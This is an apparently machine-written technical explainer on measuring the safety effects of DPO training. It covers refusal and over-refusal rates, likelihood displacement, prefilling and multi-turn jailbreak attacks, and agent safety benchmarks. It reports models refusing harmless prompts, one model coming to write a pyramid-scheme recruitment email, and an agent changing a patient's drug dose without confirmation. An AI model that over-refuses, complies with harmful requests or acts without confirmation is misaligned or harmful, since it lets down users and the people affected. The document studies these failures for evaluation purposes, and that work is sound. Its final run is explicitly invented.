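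| Method | Safe prompts refused, fully or partly | Unsafe prompts answered harmlessly |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO, helpfulness labels, pairs with an unsafe chosen response removed | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO, safety labels | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| SafeRLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

Changing the labels from helpfulness to safety raised the share of harmless answers from 14.5% to 81.5%. The DPO loss does not inherently favour refusal, so whether the refusal rate rises or falls depends on the preference pairs.

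Removing pairs with an unsafe chosen response helped much less. When the chosen response is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, SafeDPO reverses the label so that the model is trained to prefer the safe response. It discards pairs in which both are unsafe. An optional setting also requires a wider margin between safe and unsafe responses, but Kim and colleagues found high safety even without it.

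The improvement came with more over-refusal. SafeDPO refused 31 of the 250 safe prompts (12.4%), compared with 10 for DPO with safety labels. Smaller differences in the table are less certain. SafeRLHF refused 8 safe prompts, which is too close to 10 to show that it is less cautious than DPO with safety labels. A model that gave no unsafe answers on the 200 unsafe prompts could still have a true unsafe-answer rate of up to about 1.5%.

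The measured effect of this caution on helpfulness depended on the judge. On the test questions from the training dataset, GPT-4 rated SafeDPO's answers the most helpful, but Kim and colleagues suggest that its helpfulness ratings partly reflect safety. Human annotators gave SafeDPO's answers a helpfulness score of 0.50, compared with 0.87 for the starting supervised model. Some of that drop is intended, since many of the questions are unsafe and an unsafe answer can be helpful to the person asking.

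### When training on refusals reduces refusal

DPO can lower a model's refusal rate even when the training is meant only to raise it. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin and colleagues tried to raise the refusal rates of Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. They had each model write two answers to every training prompt from SORRY-Bench, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it was marked as preferred. If both refused or both complied, a separate reward model chose between them. They ran DPO on each model's own pairs and held out 15% of the data for testing.

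| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO | Mean change in chosen log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B IT | 80.5% | 54.8% | −59.2 nats |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% | −48.1 nats |

These refusal rates are for the training prompts, and the rates on held-out prompts fell similarly. Before training, Llama wrote two nearly identical refusals to a request for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but after training it wrote the email.

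Pairs like this one made up most of the data. For over 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, so the label only ranked one refusal above the other. If Llama's initial refusal rate of 74.4% also holds for the responses in its pairs, at most about 9% of the pairs contained one refusal and one compliant response, and only those pairs could have taught the model that refusing is better than complying.

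The DPO loss on a pair of refusals does not depend on how often the model refuses. Let $p_{\text{refuse}}$ be the total probability of all possible refusals to a prompt. The log-probability of any particular refusal $y$ is then

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \log p_{\text{refuse}} + \log \pi(y \mid x, \text{refusal})$$

The log-probability of a particular refusal is $\log p_{\text{refuse}}$, where $p_{\text{refuse}}$ is the probability that the model refuses, plus the log-probability of that wording given that it refuses. When both responses in a pair are refusals, $\log p_{\text{refuse}}$ is the same for both and cancels out of the margin. The loss can therefore fall while the model refuses less often, and no part of the loss counteracts this decline. Likelihood displacement causes the decline, and it is strongest when the two responses have similar internal representations.

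Razin and colleagues tested three remedies. The first added a supervised term to the loss. The second replaced the models' own answers with SORRY-Bench's "gold" responses, which were human-labelled and came from a varied set of models. The third kept only the 5% of pairs whose responses were least similar, according to a length-normalised CHES score.

| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama | Effect on refusal rate |
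|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all self-generated pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large fall |
| With a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | No fall |
| Human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | No fall |
| Least similar 5% of pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Larger rise than with the supervised term |

Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but keeping more made refusal rates fall again. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have the lowest similarity scores, so the filter mostly kept pairs that clearly showed whether to refuse. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two compliant answers, lowered the refusal rate about as much as training on the full dataset.

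In the filtered runs, the chosen responses became much less probable even though the models refused more often. The formula above helps explain this. If Llama's refusal probability fell from 74.4% to 33.4% on every prompt, each refusal would lose only 0.8 nats. Even if 41% of prompts went from certain refusal to one refusal in a thousand answers, the average loss would be 2.8 nats. In the unfiltered Llama run, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 48.1 nats, so most of the fall must come from the wording of the responses rather than from less frequent refusal. A model can stop using one form of refusal and still refuse in other words, so the log-probability of chosen responses is a poor substitute for the refusal rate.

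### Safer models and over-refusal in the Egida study

DPO made models safer when every pair contrasted a safe response with an unsafe one. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used it on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion. The rejected responses were each model's own unsafe answers to Egida prompts, and the chosen responses were safe answers from Mistral 7B and Phi 3 Small. The researchers preferred Mistral's answers because they were more elaborate than Phi's, which were often just one-sentence refusals.

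Training reduced the attack success rate by 10% to 30% on topics and jailbreak styles absent from the training data. For three of the four models, most of the gain came from the first 2,000 pairs. The smaller Qwen model improved steadily as the number of pairs grew. Training cost as little as $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one.

The difference from the SORRY-Bench result fits the explanation based on similar pairs, since no Egida pair consisted of two refusals. However, the two studies also used different models, prompts and judges. The filtered and human-labelled runs of Razin and colleagues are stronger evidence that the choice of pairs matters, because the models and prompt source stayed the same.

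Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues checked for over-refusal with OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look toxic, which has a main set of about 80,000 prompts and a harder set of about 1,000. They identified refusals by searching for phrases, so the exact rates are less reliable than large changes in them. Refusal rates stayed fairly stable up to about 6,500 training pairs for every model except Llama 70B, whose rate rose above 20% on both sets with close to 4,000 pairs. Llama 70B was also the safest of the four models. Its free-form answers to general-knowledge questions shared far less wording with the reference answers than before, which could be another effect of refusing too often.

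Llama 8B also became too cautious with larger training sets. At 50,000 pairs, it refused up to 35% of the prompts in the main OR-Bench set and 70% in the harder one. Qwen 72B remained stable even at 100,000 pairs. Llama 70B and Qwen 72B are similar in size and had the same batch size and learning rate, so these factors cannot fully explain why only the Llama model became so cautious. Each model family's original training probably matters, but the study does not identify which part.

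Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise against mixing ordinary preference pairs with safety pairs, because every mixture they tried gave a higher attack success rate than safety pairs alone. But attack success rate does not measure over-refusal, and examples of helpful answers are an obvious way to teach a model when not to refuse. A developer who followed the advice would need to check with particular care whether the model refuses harmless prompts.

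### Whether DPO reinforces refusals or suppresses harmful answers

DPO can make a model safer by lowering the probability of harmful answers, without making refusals much more probable. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that this is its main effect. They see it as a weakness, because an attacker may find some other harmful answer that training did not suppress.

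Zhao and colleagues base part of their case on the gradient, which shrinks as the margin grows. The gradient gives equal weight to raising the log-probability of the safe response and lowering that of the harmful one, so the formula does not show that suppression is stronger, but it does show that reinforcement of the refusal can stop early. At β = 0.5, the value they used, both weights fall to about 1% of their initial size after the margin has improved by 10 nats. At β = 0.1, they would still be at 54%, so a smaller β would delay the problem.

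Their experiments support the argument more directly. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B on pairs of a safe answer and a harmful answer. The harmful answers came from a copy of the model that they had trained to comply with harmful requests. They then tested the models with prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer and lets the model continue, and with multi-turn attacks, which lead up to a harmful request over several messages. DOOR, the method they propose, combines supervised training on refusals with a separate loss that lowers the probability of harmful answers. The table gives the results for Llama.

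| Method | Prefilling attacks that succeed | Multi-turn attacks that succeed | XSTest refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| Supervised training on refusals | 7.1% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 48.9% | 40.7% |

Supervised training only raises the probability of safe answers, yet it protected Llama against prefilling much better than DPO did. The result was similar for Gemma, where 1.0% of attacks succeeded after supervised training and 6.0% after DPO. DPO also lowered the average probability of the words of a refusal after a harmful opening. This is good evidence that DPO failed to teach the models to recover from a harmful start, but it does not show that refusals became less probable as a first response to a plain request. Multi-turn attacks on Gemma, however, succeeded less often after DPO (44.6%) than after supervised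 training (50.5%) or DOOR (52.5%).

Zhao and colleagues describe the XSTest column as refusals of benign requests, and conclude that DPO leads to more over-refusal. The published rates, including a rise from 40.9% to 45.6%, are surprisingly high compared with the 0% to 12.4% that Kim and colleagues measured for their models. A perfect model would refuse all 200 unsafe prompts and none of the 250 safe ones, which is 44% of the whole benchmark. If the published rates cover all 450 prompts, the rise could include more correct refusals, and would be weak evidence of over-refusal.

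They also report that over-refusal often fell during longer training while resistance to prefilling improved, unlike in the largest Egida runs with Llama 8B. One likely reason is that their training included ordinary helpful examples, which made up 80% of the loss weight. More safety training therefore need not make a model refuse more harmless requests if the training continues to include helpful examples.

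### How refusals can double while reward accuracy stays near 50%

Measured by the difference in next-token probabilities, DPO changed the models of Zhao and colleagues mainly in the first few tokens of a response. A change there can have a large effect on behaviour but a small one on the probability of a whole response. In the following constructed example, the first token decides whether the model refuses or complies. Each held-out pair has a refusal as the chosen response and a compliant answer as the rejected one, and training raises the chance of refusing from 0.3 to 0.6. The first token then adds this much to the log-probability margin:

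$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.3} - \ln\frac{0.4}{0.7} = 0.69 + 0.56 = 1.25 \text{ nats}$$

The remaining tokens also affect the margin. Suppose each response has another 100 tokens, and training changes each token's log-probability by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 nats. If these changes are independent, their combined effect on the margin has a standard deviation of $0.5\sqrt{200} \approx 7$ nats. The margin then rises for only 57% of pairs, because its average change of 1.25 nats is small compared with this standard deviation.

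| Standard deviation from the remaining tokens | Reward accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 nats | 100% |
| 2 nats | 73% |
| 7 nats | 57% |
| 20 nats | 52% |

The refusal rate doubles in every row. With a standard deviation of 7 nats and β = 0.1, the mean loss on these pairs is about 0.690, barely below its starting value of 0.693. Someone who saw only the evaluation log could easily conclude that the model had learned nothing.

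Ranking accuracy would change even less. If the reference model's margins are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 30 nats, ranking accuracy rises from 50% to just under 52%.

The refusal rate also reveals the change with fewer test cases than accuracy on preference pairs does. With 100 prompts before and after training, a rise from 30% to 60% is far larger than sampling error. An accuracy of 57% on 100 pairs has a 95% interval of about 47% to 67%, so it could be chance. Distinguishing 57% from 50% would take about 190 pairs.

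The example applies to held-out pairs. On the training pairs, DPO also learns the particular wording of each response, and continued training would normally raise reward accuracy well above 57%. The later tokens might also change in a consistent direction instead of at random, which could raise or lower held-out accuracy. Reward accuracy can therefore be low even when refusals have changed a lot, but low accuracy is not evidence that they have.

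### Internal changes and harmful actions

A refusal rate measures how often a model declines requests, but not what training changed inside the model. The model might have become better at recognising harmful requests, or it might have learned to decline whenever certain words appear. It might also still be able to write harmful text but have become more likely to open with a refusal. All three changes could produce the same refusal rate on a set of plainly worded harmful requests.

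Other tests can help distinguish these possibilities. Harmless prompts with alarming words, like those in XSTest, test whether the model reacts to vocabulary. Prefilling attacks supply the opening words of the model's answer and test whether it can still refuse. Zhao and colleagues also plotted the internal activations of Gemma 2 2B for safe and harmful answers. After DPO, the pattern looked much like the original model's, whereas a token-weighted version of DOOR separated the two kinds of answer more clearly. Such plots compress thousands of dimensions into two and can distort distances, so they are weaker evidence than altering the activations and measuring whether refusals change.

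The refusal rate can completely miss harm caused by agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate, but an agent can cause harm by acting carelessly. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of the diabetes drug metformin without saying by how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and changed the record. After DPO on safety preferences, it asked the user to confirm the new dose. Neither response was a refusal, so the refusal rate would not have changed.

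In another task, a user asks the agent to send firefighters to a burning building. Plaut points out that refusing could be one of the least safe responses.

The four models he trained had already been through safety training by their developers. Yet before he trained them, one of his two evaluator models gave them only 1.39 to 1.74 out of 3 for safety on ToolEmu. They usually acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. DPO on safety improved their scores considerably. After a further round of DPO on helpfulness, they kept on average 84% of that gain, measured against models trained only on helpfulness.

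Safer agents were generally less helpful, even though the training data included trajectories that scored well on both safety and helpfulness. Plaut could not tell whether the cause was DPO, the amount of data or a real conflict between the two goals. He tested only one benchmark and models of up to 14 billion parameters, so larger agents may behave differently. A safety test for any agent has to cover the actions the agent takes as well as the requests it declines.

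## Reading accuracy, margins, refusal rate and win rate together

Rising pair accuracy is a fair sign of better answers only while the policy is close to the reference model. Later in training, accuracy can keep rising while the model's answers get worse. Developers therefore need to compare accuracies and margins with refusal and win rates, which are measured on text the model writes itself.

### Whether pair accuracy predicts win rate

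Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with win rate in two experiments on Pythia 2.8B. In the first, they tested checkpoints from one epoch of DPO on HH-RLHF. At each checkpoint, GPT-4 compared the model's answers to 500 training prompts with the reference model's answers. Both measures rose at first, but then the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising and the loss on test pairs kept falling. A developer who stopped at the lowest validation loss would have missed the checkpoint with the highest win rate. With 500 answers, a win rate near 50% has a 95% interval of about ±4.4 points, so small differences between neighbouring checkpoints could be due to chance.

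In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues multiplied the reference model's log-probability margin in the loss by a coefficient γ. They trained models with nine values of γ from 0 to 2, where γ = 1 is ordinary DPO. A larger γ makes the reference model's ranking errors harder to correct. With γ at 1.25 or more, accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction. Among models whose weights were further from the reference model's, higher accuracy came with a lower win rate. Chen and colleagues suspect that optimising the margin too strongly damages the writing ability a model acquires in its original training, but they did not test this.

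*AMaPO* (2025), a later paper on a DPO variant, relies on this result and uses ranking accuracy as its main measure, because win rates take a lot of compute to measure throughout training. *AMaPO* says that ranking accuracy predicts performance within a certain range of KL divergence, but the plots of Chen and colleagues show distance between model weights, not KL divergence, so they do not give such a range. *AMaPO* also treats the sign of a method's training score as equivalent to the ranking for most DPO-style methods. This is wrong for DPO itself, because the score also depends on the reference model's margin.

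The evidence for reward accuracy is less favourable. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, a variant whose loss reaches zero at a fixed margin, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Reward accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. Training loss predicted win rate no better than reward accuracy did.

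Win rate did depend on how far the policy had moved. It rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and with a weak KL constraint most runs peaked within the first quarter of an epoch. The researchers described the curve with a formula from earlier work on RLHF:

$$\text{win rate} \approx d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ are fitted to the data, and the curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The curve's error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the results support a curve that rises and then falls, but not this exact formula.

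The correlation between accuracy and win rate can also be zero when win rate rises and then falls as accuracy increases. Suppose five checkpoints have accuracies of 55%, 60%, 65%, 70% and 75%, and win rates of 50%, 56%, 58%, 56% and 50%. The correlation is zero, although both measures rise together up to the third checkpoint. The lack of correlation in the 2024 study is therefore compatible with the early agreement that Chen and colleagues found. The two studies also measured different kinds of accuracy on different tasks.

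In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) give a theoretical reason for the mismatch. They set two conditions for evaluating a model from preference data. If the model always gives the same response, its score should rise with the probability that raters prefer that response. If the model gives several kinds of response, each should count in proportion to how often the model produces it. They prove that only a form of win rate meets both conditions. Pair accuracy fails the second because it counts pairs of responses that the model may almost never write.

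The theorem concerns what preference comparisons alone can justify, so a developer with another requirement, such as refusing dangerous requests, still has to measure it separately. Zhang and Ranganath also claim that neither reward accuracy nor ranking accuracy correlates much with win rate, but the 2024 study they cite tested only reward accuracy.

A small example from that study shows that policies with the same DPO loss and accuracy can give very different answers. The same two responses form both training pairs, each is the chosen one once, and the reference model gives them equal probability. The loss is at its minimum whenever the policy also gives them equal probability. The policy could give each 50%, or it could give nearly all the probability to a third response that is not in the data.

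### Recent runs in which the measures agree or diverge

Ranking and answer quality often improve together. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) reports that all of its ranked-preference methods ordered responses better than the base models did. Its two best methods won between 51% and 95% of comparisons with the base models. In *Thomson* (2026), accuracy and reward margin rose over two stages of DPO, and the final checkpoint earned more reward than the starting model on held-out tasks, however many attempts it had. These results compare finished models with their starting points, so they do not show that the more accurate of two checkpoints from the same run writes better answers.

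Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, provides a case where they diverged. He tried 16 DPO configurations on Qwen3.5 9B, using 161 pairs of good and bad actions by a customer-service agent. He printed the training figures for three of them:

| Training steps | β | Learning rate | Reward accuracy | Mean reward margin | Mean chosen reward | Performance on tasks |
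|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.000005 | 93% | 2.83 | +0.03 | Improved in three of four domains |
| 150 | 0.20 | 0.000005 | 91% | 3.93 | −0.28 | Collapsed in banking |
| 150 | 0.15 | 0.000008 | 94% | 5.05 | −1.16 | Collapsed in airline and retail |

The accuracies are practically the same, since a three-point difference on 161 pairs amounts to at most five pairs. The margin grew as performance got worse. The cleanest comparison is between the first two runs, which differ only in the number of steps. Tang concludes that a positive average reward for chosen responses is a better sign of a good checkpoint than accuracy or margin. His evidence comes from one model and has no error bars, and the training pairs came from the same tasks as the test.

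That rule conflicts with the summarisation study, in which Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rate against the fall in log-probability of held-out chosen responses. Win rate rose at first as the chosen responses became less likely, then declined. A negative chosen reward is therefore a good reason to test the model's answers, but not enough to justify discarding a checkpoint.

Choosing the checkpoint with the largest margin is riskier. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) did this for a DPO run that generated new pairs during training and in which the rewards of chosen responses were rising. Among the three runs Tang reports, the same rule would have selected the run that had the lowest chosen reward and had failures in two domains.

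Accuracy also doesn't measure how strong each preference is. Chittepu and colleagues' most accurate model had a lower win rate than a less accurate one. They also measured how well each model's implicit reward margins correlated with differences in UltraFeedback scores. The less accurate model had the higher correlation and the best overall result on RewardBench. A developer whose dataset includes scores can compute this correlation with almost no extra work.

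Some apparent gains in accuracy come partly from a change of measure. *AgenticGen* (2026), on a system that makes advertising videos, reports that DPO raised average preference accuracy from 50.2% to 57.4%. The 50.2% is a ranking accuracy, based on the supervised model's sequence likelihoods, while the 57.4% is a reward accuracy, based on implicit rewards. Measuring the improvement would require comparing ranking accuracy before and after DPO, and testing the reward accuracy against 50%.

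### A persona that DPO mostly failed to teach

Training on preference pairs can succeed without making the intended behaviour common in a model's own answers. In the comments under a LessWrong post, *why does off model sft degrade capabilities*, two people describe attempts to make a model talk like a pirate, with pirate-style answers as the chosen responses and normal answers as the rejected ones.

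The first commenter trained Qwen3 30B on answers written by a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Qwen3 30B did not reliably learn the persona, even with longer training, a higher learning rate or the DPOP penalty. Lowering β worked best, but the pirate speech remained inconsistent and the model sometimes produced broken text. The second commenter also found that Qwen3 30B did not generally learn the persona. This commenter then added a sentence to every prompt, in training and testing, asking the model to play a fictional character. Qwen3 235B then answered like a pirate on about 60% of held-out prompts.

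The second commenter explains that DPO can bring out a behaviour only if the model represents the difference between the responses as that behaviour, and if the behaviour is not too unlikely at the start. The arithmetic supports the second condition. At β = 0.1, a reward margin of 0.8 between every pirate answer and every normal one multiplies the odds of a pirate answer by only about 3,000, as in the earlier calculation for correct answers. If the model initially talked like a pirate in one of every ten million answers, it would now do so in 0.03% of them. If the added sentence had raised the initial rate to 1%, the final rate would be 97%, with the same reward accuracy of 100%.

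This was an informal test, and the successful run used a larger model as well as a different prompt. The comments don't include how often the larger model talked like a pirate with the added sentence but without DPO. They also include no accuracies or margins, so the models in the failed runs may not have learned even their training pairs.

### Patterns and how to check their causes

Combinations of measurements narrow down the cause further than any single one does. The table assumes that the accuracy calculation itself is correct.

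| Pattern | Likely cause | Check that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Margins near zero, refusals unchanged | Training barely changed the model, often because the learning rate is too low | Train on 50 pairs at a higher learning rate and see whether the loss falls |
| High training accuracy, held-out accuracy near chance | The implicit reward depends on particular wordings, or the model memorised noisy labels | Test reworded training pairs, and train an explicit reward model on the same data |
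| Wide held-out margins centred on zero | Ties or arbitrary labels, or a model that relies on the wrong feature | Have new annotators label a sample, and compare the margins with differences in length |
| High reward accuracy, low ranking accuracy | The reference model's ranking errors survived | Measure the reference model's ranking accuracy on the same pairs, with sums and per-token averages |
| Rising margins, falling chosen log-probability, falling refusals | Likelihood displacement from refusals to harmful answers | Read the new answers, then retrain without pairs of two refusals |
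| Refusals rising on harmful and harmless prompts alike | A general shift towards refusing | Compare the change in the odds of refusal on both sets, then retrain with helpful examples added |

If an explicit reward model ranks held-out pairs well but the implicit reward ranks them at chance, the problem is the implicit reward. If both score near 50%, the cause is more likely to be noisy labels or a change of task.

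If the model previously refused many harmless requests, the training may be meant to lower the refusal rate on those prompts, so a drop there is not necessarily a fault. The likelihood-displacement pattern concerns refusals of harmful requests.

### An invented run from start to finish

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer uses DPO with β = 0.1 to make a chat model refuse dangerous requests more often. The evaluation uses 1,000 held-out pairs, 400 harmful prompts, 400 harmless prompts that sound alarming, and 500 ordinary prompts for the win rate against the reference model. The losses, margins and log-probability changes are averages over the held-out pairs.

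| Measure | Reference model | Step 100 | Step 600 | Step 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward accuracy, training pairs | none (all ties) | 54% | 75% | 93% |
| Reward accuracy, held-out pairs | none (all ties) | 53% | 68% | 74% |
| Ranking accuracy, held-out pairs | 44% | 44% | 47% | 52% |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.691 | 0.595 | 0.540 |
| Reward margin | 0 | 0.005 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Change in chosen log-probability (nats) | 0 | +0.02 | −1.5 | −24 |
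| Change in rejected log-probability (nats) | 0 | −0.03 | −5.5 | −36 |
| Refusals, harmful prompts | 62% | 63% | 78% | 49% |
| Refusals, harmless prompts | 5% | 5% | 6% | 4% |
| Win rate | not applicable | 50% | 57% | 54% |

At step 100, margins are near zero and refusals have hardly changed. The developer trains a separate copy on 50 pairs at a higher learning rate, and its loss on them falls quickly. The code works and the pairs are learnable, so the model has not trained for long enough. The developer lets the run continue.

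By step 600, reward accuracy is well above chance but ranking accuracy is only 47%. The reference model started at 44%, so most of the errors were there before training. Ranking accuracy is 57% when log-probabilities are averaged per token, which suggests that longer chosen responses are part of the reason. Neither result is a reason for a change, because the refusal rate has risen by 16 percentage points on harmful prompts and only one point on harmless ones, and the model's answers to ordinary prompts win more often than they lose. The log-probability of chosen responses has fallen by 1.5 nats on average, but refusals of harmful prompts have increased, so the lost probability has not gone to harmful answers on any large scale.

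At step 1,800, the model refuses fewer harmful prompts than it did before training, even though the usual training log shows that both reward accuracies are higher, the margin has tripled and the held-out loss is still falling. The win rate is also a weak indicator of this problem, because its fall from 57% to 54% on 500 prompts could easily be chance and none of those prompts is harmful.

The large fall in chosen log-probability suggests likelihood displacement. The developer reads 50 answers to prompts that the model has stopped refusing and finds that nearly all of them give real help with the dangerous request, so the judge has not misclassified them. In 60% of the training pairs, both responses are refusals. The developer removes those pairs and retrains from the reference model. After 1,800 steps, the new model refuses 81% of harmful prompts and 7% of harmless ones.

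The second run also had less data, which might have helped by itself. To check, the developer removes 60% of the original pairs at random and trains a third model. This model refuses only 52% of harmful prompts, so the improvement came from removing particular pairs rather than from having less data.

### A short evaluation protocol

1. Measure the reference model first. Record its ranking accuracy, its refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts, and its scores on a few general benchmarks.
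2. Use the same prompts, system prompt, sampling settings and judge before and after training. Train with the prompt that the deployed model will receive.
3. Compare results prompt by prompt, using McNemar's test for refusals.
4. Report every difference with an interval and the number of prompts behind it.
5. Choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and report results on another.

The system prompt can matter as much as the preference data. When Tang trained an adapter without the agent's planning prompt but deployed it with that prompt, the average task reward fell from 0.349 to 0.296. The general benchmarks reduce reliance on a single judge. For the same reason, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of how to select pairs for online DPO, reports changes in benchmark accuracy alongside win rates from a judge model.

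McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which the model's behaviour changed. Let $b$ be the number of prompts where it went from complying to refusing, and $c$ the number where it went from refusing to complying. If training had no effect on the refusal rate, the two numbers should be about equal. The test statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In the invented run, the model refused 248 of the 400 harmful prompts before training and 312 at step 600. Suppose it started refusing 76 and stopped refusing 12. The statistic is 64²/88 = 46.5, far beyond chance. On the harmless prompts, refusals rose from 20 to 24, with 10 changes in one direction and 6 in the other. With so few changes, an exact calculation is better. Sixteen coin tosses give a split at least as uneven as 10 to 6 about 45% of the time, so this rise could well be noise.

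The approximate 95% interval for a paired difference on $n$ prompts is

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The refusal rate rose by 16 ± 4.3 points on the harmful prompts and 1 ± 2 points on the harmless ones. The second result is consistent with no change in over-refusal, but also with a rise of up to 3 points, which would be more than half the original rate.

Both formulas assume independent prompts with one answer each. If the model answers each prompt several times, the developer can resample whole prompts instead, or whole requests if the test set contains many jailbreak versions of the same request.

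Using a separate set of prompts for the final report corrects for the bias from picking a checkpoint that scored well partly by luck. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and each one's win rate is measured on 500 prompts. If the measurement errors were independent, the highest of the ten win rates would exceed the true value by about 3.4 percentage points on average. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint makes the errors more alike, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.
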